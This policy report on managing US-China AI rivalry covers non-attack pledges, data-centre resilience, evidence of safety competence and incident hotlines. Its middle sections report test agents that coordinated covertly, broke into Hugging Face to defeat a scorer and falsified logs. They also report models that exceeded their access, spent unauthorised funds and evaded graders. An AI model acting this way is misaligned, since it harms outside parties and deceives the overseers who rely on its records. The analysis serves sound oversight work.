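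RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about what AGI would do might make the pressure to act especially strong. That uncertainty might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they don't know how large or near the danger is.

The low estimate is reasonable for war between nuclear powers, but it is less reassuring about sabotage, because an untraceable cyberattack is far less risky for the attacker than war. The estimate also dates from 2025, before Bessent's remark about China pulling away, which is close to the belief that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous.

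The revised paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still argues that states are relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes sense if AGI gives its owner better weapons and intelligence, since the owner could then attack at less risk. In a partial precedent, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first bomb test in 1964, when the United States was far ahead, but decided against it.

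The leading state may therefore worry most about a relatively unlikely attack, while the follower has at least as much to fear, so a promise not to attack would have to bind both.

### The agreement between India and Pakistan

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, a commitment Washington could make official doctrine. Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but thinks promises could be a basis for other confidence-building measures.

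India and Pakistan have a similar agreement about nuclear sites. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. In 1985 the two countries' leaders agreed informally not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Their governments signed a written agreement on 31 December 1988, and it took effect in 1991.

The agreement is short. Each country promises not to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations, or to help anyone else do so. Every 1 January, each gives the other the latitude and longitude of its installations. There are no inspections or penalties, and the governments do not publish the lists.

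After the first exchange, in 1992, the press reported that each country had left out an enrichment plant. The exchanges continued anyway, through a limited war in 1999, a long military stand-off in 2001–02 and the fighting of May 2025. Neither country is confirmed to have attacked the other's nuclear installations.

It is hard to know how much the agreement has helped prevent attacks. Both countries have had nuclear weapons for most of this time, and bombing a reactor near the border could spread radiation over the attacker's own territory. A government planning an attack could also keep sending its list until the day it attacked. But a refusal to send the list would be a warning, much like a refusal to admit inspectors under the Stockholm agreement, and the exchange requires very little effort from either side.

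### A list of data centres

An agreement on AI could borrow this structure, but several parts would have to change.

| | India and Pakistan, 1988 | A possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, stores of radioactive material | Data centres above an agreed power capacity, and perhaps the power stations that supply them |
| What each side promises not to do | Destroy or damage a site, directly or indirectly | The same, and also tamper with models, training runs or chips |
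| What each side discloses | Coordinates, every 1 January and after any change | Coordinates and power capacity, perhaps every three months |
| How the other side can check | Its own intelligence | Satellite images for large sites, but little for small ones |

Military planners would object that an enemy could use such a list to find targets. This hardly matters for the largest data centres, because satellites can already find them. But the owner of a secret one would have to choose between keeping it secret and listing it for protection. A rival that later found a huge unlisted data centre would have good reason to be suspicious. The list would therefore also help the follower, by making a hidden project slightly harder to explain away.

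A promise not to attack data centres would be weaker than the promise between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. A damaged data centre releases no radiation, so attacking one is less dangerous for the attacker. A bombed reactor is also impossible to miss, whereas the owner of a sabotaged training run may never know that anyone interfered. States could tell fairly easily whether a promise not to use missiles had been kept. A promise not to hack would be more useful, since hacking is the more likely form of attack, but it would be less believable because breaches would be very hard to detect.

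Spying would make this worse, because a spy who can copy files from a developer's computers can often alter them too. The victim can't easily tell whether an intruder came to steal information or to cause damage. Neither government would agree to stop gathering intelligence on the other's AI, and Mazarr wants the United States to do more of it.

Governments would also have to decide whose sites the agreement protects. American companies run data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere, and the host country might not want its territory on an American list of protected sites. Protecting sites in wartime would be even harder. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would treat data centres that ran military systems as ordinary targets. A more realistic promise would rule out only peacetime attacks meant to slow a rival's progress in AI.

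An unconditional promise would also conflict with MAIM, which Hendrycks and Khoja describe as relying on the threat of sabotage to enforce limits on dangerous projects. The two sides could instead promise not to attack a declared site unless it was used for fully automated AI research. This would assure each side that its site would be left alone if it complied, and the threat needs that assurance to work. But the promise would require a definition of such research and a way to inspect for it, and governments have neither. An unconditional promise is easier to write, though a government that expected a sudden jump in its rival's AI capabilities would probably break it.

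### Making an attack pointless

A state can also arrange its AI programme so that an attack would achieve little. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to avert an attack: protecting the target, threatening to retaliate, and offering the attacker something better. Threatening to retaliate works poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace, which makes protection appealing.

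Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, centres on protection. The United States would disperse, harden and duplicate its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society to keep working through cyberattacks and other AI-related emergencies. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. In his view, peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, and a standing threat to strike first would have undermined it.

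Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the same history. A nuclear force that can ride out a first strike and still retaliate gives the enemy little reason to attack and its owner no reason to fire in haste. They want to make the American AI industry similarly resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid a disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

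Dispersing a project across many sites can make it much harder to stop. Suppose an attack on a data centre has an 80 per cent chance of disabling it. The attacker then has the same chance of stopping a project that depends on that one site. If the project has 20 sites and can continue with any three, the attacker must disable at least 18, and its chance of success falls to 21 per cent. With the costs used earlier in the formal model, the rival would need to think domination 97 per cent likely before an attack made sense, up from 25 per cent with a single site.

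These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently. If all 20 sites used the same software, hackers who found one flaw in it might disable them all at once, so dispersal protects better against missiles than against sabotage.

How a state protects its sites also affects what its rivals think. Mazarr's measures include hiding parts of the infrastructure, which would defeat the purpose of exchanging lists of sites and make every kind of verification harder. A state can get much of the same protection by having more sites than it needs, and it can declare them all.

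Supporters of MAIM object more fundamentally, because it works only while projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

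The danger is probably greatest while the hardening is under way. Once the 20 sites are running, an attack is unlikely to succeed, so a rival has little reason to try. But if a rival is 80 per cent confident that it could stop the project this year, and would be only 21 per cent confident next year, it has the usual motive for a preventive attack. States would therefore do better to disperse their data centres early, while most leaders still doubt that a decisive advantage is close.

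Mazarr expects states to have time to build resilience because he thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment of decisive danger. If he is wrong, resilience may come too late, because large data centres take a year or more to build. A government that waited for signs of a sudden jump would also be moving its chips just when its rivals were most afraid.

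## Showing a foreign government that AI developers are competent at safety

Even if a state protects its data centres from attack, other countries may still fear an accident inside them or a system that nobody can stop. To calm those fears, the state needs competence-based reassurance. Private companies build most of the leading models, so a foreign government needs to know whether these companies can find dangerous behaviour and stop it in time. It also needs to know whether the companies' own government can make them do so when they would rather carry on.

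AI safety depends on both skilled developers and government oversight. A skilled company that answers to nobody may still take dangerous risks to stay ahead of a competitor, and even the strictest government can't order a company to fix a fault that nobody has found.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it costs in secrets | How a developer could stage it |
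|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Which dangers the company says it watches for, and what it promises to do about them | Almost nothing | Write a strict one and ignore it, or loosen it when a model comes close to a limit |
| Test results | How one model behaved in particular tests | Little for a score, more if outsiders want the questions and full records | Choose easy tests, train the model on similar ones, or test a different version |
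| Safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough | Why the company believes the system is safe, and what that belief depends on | Security arrangements and known weaknesses | Start from the conclusion and collect arguments for it |
| Outside audit | Whether people with access to staff and records agree with the company | Much the same, but only the auditors see it | Pick a friendly auditor, narrow the questions or cut the report |
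| Foreign or joint evaluators | What the worried government's own people found | The most, because the evaluators work for a rival | Show them a specially prepared model or site |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published frameworks that list dangerous AI abilities and the safeguards each would require. A new framework is weak evidence of competence, because a careless company could copy one. It becomes more useful once outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it did.

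Test results are more informative, but rare failures are hard to rule out. If a model never misbehaves in 300 test runs, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1 in 100 such runs. A developer that launched 20,000 agents could still have nearly 200 of them misbehaving. Testers also have to watch what a model does, because it may not admit to misbehaving when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated and most would not admit it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

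Safety cases come from older industries. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. For AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a developer could argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to. For systems far more capable than people, the developer might have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems. A foreign government would find it easiest to check the claim that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, but that claim becomes harder to make as models improve. To support a claim about controls, the developer would have to describe them to a rival government that might want to bypass them.

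A safety case can also be an empty exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years.

Foreign evaluators have already tested American models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, and AISI had deliberately left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that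 AISI published this in August and found such behaviour in OpenAI agents too.

AISI's willingness to embarrass American companies makes its findings easier to believe. The episode also shows that evaluators can contribute to accidents, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. But Britain is an ally, and an American company would be far less willing to give Chinese officials a model without safeguards, because they would learn how well it could hack.

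The two governments could instead agree on a set of tests, which each developer would run in front of visitors from the other side, on computers that both sides trusted. The visitors could take away only the scores, which would protect the model. But they would have to bring good test questions, and a good question about attacking a power grid reveals what the people who wrote it know.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

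A foreign government judging whether American AI developers are competent at safety has plenty of evidence from 2026. On 8 July OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents eventually posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Some took charge and assigned work to others. A few sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

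Within hours the agents worked out how to forge the codes that would prove they had solved their tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject any code they had not obtained properly. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent found working login credentials on the internet and, a day later, a way to upload a malicious dataset. Hundreds of others followed, and on 11 July the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had never set up the check they expected, so the forged codes would have passed.

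The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway. Many also wanted to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found faked commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The ones it found were all small tests, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

The faked commands may worry a foreign government more than the break-in, because most of the evidence in the table above depends on accurate records. An inspector reading a developer's logs would now have to consider whether the model had altered them, as well as whether the company had.

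### How far METR's investigation helps

METR's investigation is close to the outside audit a foreign government would want. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another American safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They read messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

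However, the investigation was limited to terms agreed with OpenAI. It covered events up to 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems after that. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's plans to fix the problem. So the best independent account of the break-in does not establish whether OpenAI could prevent another one, which is what a foreign government would most want to know.

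OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions was removed, except where noted. The investigators could not run the main model involved. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the tests.

METR admits that it considered how its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and a less honest organisation would not have made the admission. Still, a Chinese official who doubted the report would probably quote it first.

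OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but when METR pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited the investigators back twice and gave them much more data. It would have had little reason to do that if it had only wanted to stage an inspection.

In late July, shortly before METR agreed the terms of this investigation, it asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Regular investigations with standard terms would be more convincing than one whose limits the company helped set during a crisis.

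### Faults that came to light months later

On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of misbehaviour and promised to disclose such cases systematically. By mid-October its list had grown to 19. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In September, for example, OpenAI noticed that in June a model had found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it and spent some of the money to finish a task. The model had reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

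Other cases involved the AI systems that OpenAI uses to check its models. One model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The automated grader did not consistently flag this, and marked some of the model's answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has argued that when a grader misses cheating, it rewards the model for it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. In October a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation.

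Anthropic had trouble finding its own incidents too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It came across the fourth, from January, only while gathering transcripts to show METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had picked out, and found nothing else as serious.

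METR's request thus improved Anthropic's search before METR had read anything. A foreign government might get some benefit from an audit even if it never saw the results, because a company that expects auditors has a reason to search its own records more carefully.

In October Anthropic described some milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and got past limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and said the impact was minimal, but it did not name the sites, partly because naming them would expose their weaknesses. This is a good reason for secrecy,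 but without the names a foreign government can't check that the impact was minimal.

OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI gave up a planned product, which is better evidence of care than the three-month delay imagined earlier. Jain also said that development had to be safe inside the company as well as for users but, as with the imagined delay, outsiders can't see whether OpenAI still uses the model internally.

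### Incompetence or a working system

A hostile reader could make a strong case that these companies are not competent. Both companies or their partners failed at the basic precaution of keeping test agents away from the internet and each other. They took months to notice serious misbehaviour. OpenAI itself wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Zhong's commentary on *Qiushi*'s website shows that some Chinese readers took the break-in as proof that American policy neglects safety.

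The other reading is that the system worked, though slowly. The companies found the faults, published them and changed how they operate. OpenAI says it has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and now monitors all of that activity. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic has also built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company paused some training and moved teams to security work until they had met set criteria. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes, however, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is stopping.

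In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson of RAND (2026) gives this second reading some theoretical support. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Jackson suggests that AI incidents that do limited damage could be a good sign, since they show that people are learning. A foreign government that accepted this would judge a developer by how well it handles accidents rather than expect it to have none.

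Jackson also argues that a country that manages AI accidents well may benefit more from the technology than one that acquires it first. If governments come to believe this, they will find a rival's claim to be careful easier to accept, because they will see being careful as in the rival's own interests.

The number of published cases doesn't show which reading is right. A developer that finds 19 of its 20 incidents will publish as many cases as one that finds 19 of 190. A lack of published cases is even harder to interpret, because the developer may be very safe or may not be looking for incidents. If foreign governments treated every disclosure as proof of incompetence, developers would have another reason not to disclose incidents.

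A better measure is the share of incidents that a developer catches. An auditor could estimate this by planting harmless fake incidents in the developer's records. Suppose the auditor plants 50 and the developer's staff find 40 of them, along with 20 real ones. The staff seem to catch about 80 per cent of incidents, so there were probably about 25 real ones, of which they missed five. The 80 per cent figure would be too high if real incidents were better hidden than fake ones, which is likely when models try to hide what they have done. Outside testers who examined developers' monitoring in 2026 found gaps.

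The time between an incident and its discovery is also informative, and outsiders can often see it without learning any secrets. The four cases OpenAI added to its list in mid-October all dated from June, and the company learned of three of them only in August or September. If the typical delay fell to a few days in 2027, that would be good evidence of improvement, as long as the company reported the dates honestly.

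On balance, the 2026 record suggests that two of the leading developers contained their models poorly in the first half of the year and have learned a lot since. That is somewhat reassuring about accidents, because a company can repair most of the damage and do better next time. It is much less reassuring about loss of control, because there might be no chance to recover from the first serious failure. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one "we get".

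### Differences between developers

A foreign government also has to consider the developers that have disclosed less. In December 2026 the American security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison called *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its tests uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and covers 20 models. Some results follow, including several reported by InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

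| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. If 1,200 copies of each model behaved as they did in these scenarios, about 10 copies of GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat, compared with about 750 of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's models also differ greatly, so a good result for one model does not show that its developer is reliably careful.

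GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports the view that OpenAI can find and fix a fault. However, the company may have trained the new model to do well on this kind of test. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, which makes such training harder, but a model can still learn to recognise a test.

Given these figures, no assurance about American developers in general would be credible. An accident at the least careful developer could hurt other countries as much as one at OpenAI, so a foreign government would be sensible to judge the United States by the least careful developer that has a powerful model.

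### Chinese developers

Washington would ask the same questions about Chinese developers, which have made promises much like those of their American competitors. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, joined an international set of safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers.

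The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory also tested a range of Chinese and foreign models and reported that none had crossed a red line, though some had crossed yellow ones. This shows that Chinese researchers can do such work, but not that companies such as Moonshot or DeepSeek would hold back a model because of the results.

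When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web, the removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. This is better evidence than a framework because Moonshot gave up some ability that customers might have wanted. But the previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the new one was still far better at hacking.

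Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so American officials could check the 81 per cent figure themselves, but checking the 90.5 per cent figure would require a version trained on the full data. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skill back in. The measure addresses misuse by people, so it does little to show whether Moonshot could contain a model that misbehaved.

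Open weights make Chinese models easier for a rival to test, because the rival needs no invitation and the developer gives up no further secrets. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Chinese officials could fairly object that the testers worked for a competitor, but they could also repeat the tests on the same model.

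However, downloading a model does not show how its developer monitors agents inside the company. In Gray Swan's comparison, open models from Moonshot and Z.ai were among those that cheated most, as were models from the American company Nvidia. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated even more, so the results do not divide neatly by country.

American officials have less information about Chinese developers' failures. Chinese developers appear to have published nothing as detailed as OpenAI's list of cases or METR's account of the break-in. Given how many incidents American developers found once they searched, Chinese developers have probably had incidents too, and either not found them or not published them.

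### Governments that can make developers comply

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, may provide some evidence about companies, but such evidence doesn't show whether a government would step in. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before knowing what the auditors must check.

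Foreign governments could learn something from who the auditors are, what they may examine and whether they publish anything. They would learn most from an audit that found serious faults. If the company then stopped using the model, outsiders would see that the arrangement had some force. If every company passed, including those whose models cheat in half of Gray Swan's runs, a Chinese analyst would have good reason to ignore the audits. Since the accord is voluntary, even a strict audit would not prove that Washington can compel a company that refuses.

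Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover American and Chinese models sold in the European Union. Beijing and Washington may therefore each find a European report on the other country's developers more believable than one from that country itself.

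The Commission reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. These will test how far its powers reach. The incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers them. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could inspect the models on sale but not the laboratories where the most dangerous failures are likely to begin. It would also have to protect the companies' trade secrets, so outsiders might see only a summary and the size of a fine.

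China's government has shown more clearly that it can make developers comply. Companies must register generative AI services before offering them to the public, and under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions that it ought to refuse. But many of these questions concern politics and other forbidden content. An American official could conclude that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from releasing a model, but still not know whether it would block one for deceiving its testers.

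### Peer review among nuclear operators

The nuclear power industry had a similar problem after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Its plants belonged to rival states as well as private companies, and an accident at one could turn the public against all of them. In May 1989, during the Cold War, operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Experienced staff from other plants, usually from several countries, now visit each member plant about every four years. They spend two or three weeks watching how people work and interviewing staff, and they tell the plant's managers what needs to improve.

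WANO keeps these reports confidential. This encourages managers to admit faults, because neither regulators nor newspapers will read about them, but it gives a foreign government little direct evidence beyond the fact that the visits happen and that engineers from its own country take part in some. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers separate safety reviews at a government's request, and normally publishes the reports after 90 days unless the government objects. AI developers could likewise have one review for candid advice and another for outsiders to read.

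American nuclear plant operators founded their own review body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and their shared insurer takes that body's ratings into account when it sets premiums. Operators pay more to insure plants with poor ratings, even though the public never sees the ratings.

Peer review did not prevent the Fukushima disaster in 2011. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric, belonged to WANO, but WANO's reviewers concentrated on how staff ran a plant and paid little attention to whether its design could survive a huge tsunami. WANO later widened its reviews to cover aspects of design and preparation for severe accidents. METR's investigation of OpenAI had a comparable gap, since METR examined the agents' behaviour closely but left out the safeguards.

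AI companies would find such visits harder to accept. A nuclear plant in Ukraine does not compete for customers with one in Ohio, and a visiting engineer learns little that would help an enemy build weapons. An engineer from Moonshot who spent three weeks at OpenAI could learn things worth billions of dollars. The first visits would probably have to cover something narrower, such as how a company keeps its test agents off the internet. Visitors could inspect that precaution without seeing the model, and it was the one that failed most often in 2026.

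## Telling other governments about AI accidents

Even careful developers will have accidents, and some of these will do damage in other countries. A government that sees the damage has to decide whether it is under attack. An incident channel is a line of communication that governments set up in advance so that one state can quickly tell another that a harmful event was an accident, before the other state mistakes it for an attack and retaliates.

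AI accidents are especially easy to mistake for attacks, because an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign computer uses the same methods as a hacker working for an intelligence service. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that American and Chinese specialists think a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, for example if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network.

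### An agent in the power grid

Suppose the computers that control a Chinese province's power grid start to fail, and engineers find an AI agent inside the network, changing settings. It runs on rented servers in Singapore, and some of its traffic leads to an American cloud company. The agent escaped from a test in which an American developer was measuring how well it could find software flaws, but neither government knows this.

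Chinese officials could blame the failure on an attack by the American military, criminals using an American model, or a third country trying to start a quarrel. An official who advises the leadership to assume the failure was an accident will be in serious trouble if the rest of the grid fails an hour later.

With a working channel, the messages might go as follows.

| Time after discovery | Sender | Content | What the other side can check |
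|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Chinese duty officer | An agent is inside this network, coming from these addresses. Is it yours? | The addresses, against American companies' records |
| 1 hour | American duty officer | We are looking into it and do not yet know whose it is. We will write again within five hours. | Whether the next message arrives on time |
| 6 hours | American government, with the developer's help | It escaped from a company's test, and the company has shut it down. These are the passwords, software flaws and machines it used. | Whether the activity has stopped, and whether the list matches what Chinese engineers find |
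| 2 weeks | American government and the developer | How the agent escaped, what it copied and what the company has changed | The agent's records, which engineers from both sides or a third country could read |

The state harmed by an AI accident sends the first message, since it will often know about the accident before anyone else. A channel used only to admit responsibility would go unused for the first few hours, so states also need to be able to use it to ask questions.

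The second message contains almost no information, but it matters because an American duty officer can't honestly deny responsibility within an hour. That would mean checking with the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and several companies. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, proposes a military hotline on which a government could describe an AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option gives officials something true to send while they find out more. A quick denial that turned out to be false would make every later message harder to believe.

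A channel staffed by people may still be too slow. Jiang also describes a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. If programs carry out this whole exchange in seconds, the duty officers can only influence what the two governments do next.

### Why anyone would believe it

A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an incident involving a US AI system is equally likely to be an attack or an accident. If Washington would claim an accident after 95 per cent of real accidents and 90 per cent of attacks, its claim raises their estimate of the probability of an accident from 50 to only 51 per cent.

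The list of passwords, flaws and machines is much better evidence, because an attacker who handed it over would lose access to the network. Suppose the American government would provide a full list after 80 per cent of accidents, but after only 10 per cent of attacks. The estimated chance that the incident was an accident then rises to 89 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is not higher because even an honest government might hesitate if the agent had found a flaw that American intelligence wanted to keep for itself.

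Some evidence that looks reassuring is ambiguous. If the agent stops minutes after Washington promises to shut it down, that shows somebody in the United States controls it, which would also be true of an attack. Evidence that the agent had broken into American and Brazilian networks on the same night would be more reassuring, since an attacker aiming at China would have little reason to do that.

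The Chinese government has already rejected an explanation of this kind from the United States. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Washington said they had hit it by mistake because of a faulty map.

### Nuclear accidents in 1971 and 1986

Two nuclear agreements show what a more developed arrangement could contain. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each would also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with them, if these could create such a risk. Either side could ask the other for information, and urgent messages would go over the direct line they had set up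 in 1963.

The clause on interference fits AI well because a government whose warning computers start behaving abnormally only has to report what it sees. It does not have to know the cause or accuse anyone first.

States adopted the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in response to the Soviet Union's failure to promptly report the accident at Chernobyl. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than a thousand kilometres away detected the radioactivity, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet government made its first public announcement that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

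Governments agreed on the convention within five months. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must then send whatever it knows about the cause, the quantity released, the weather and the steps it is taking. Each state also names a contact point that is available at all hours.

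Like the convention, an AI agreement would need to list what a notice must contain and to cover private companies under a state's jurisdiction as well as the state itself. The 1971 agreement does neither. It could leave companies out because the two governments owned the weapons.

Al-Sayed (2026), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, similarly considers an AI channel modelled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up these centres in 1987 and use them to exchange notices under arms control agreements around the clock. Many people have suggested them as a model for AI. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* sees some merit in this, partly because a short standard form would make governments think about technical and organisational questions in advance. But the centres pass on what governments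 know about their own actions, and American officials learned of some AI break-ins only because companies reported themselves.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident makes it voluntary to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would do so. Governments would probably want the same exception in an AI agreement, but that would leave out military systems, whose accidents are the most likely to start a war.

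Neither agreement solves the problem of detecting accidents. Sweden could measure the fallout from Chernobyl, so Moscow could not keep the accident secret for long. An AI agent may leave few traces in a foreign network, or traces that point to the wrong country. A government that expects nobody to notice an accident has less reason to report it.

### Three months in Australia

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

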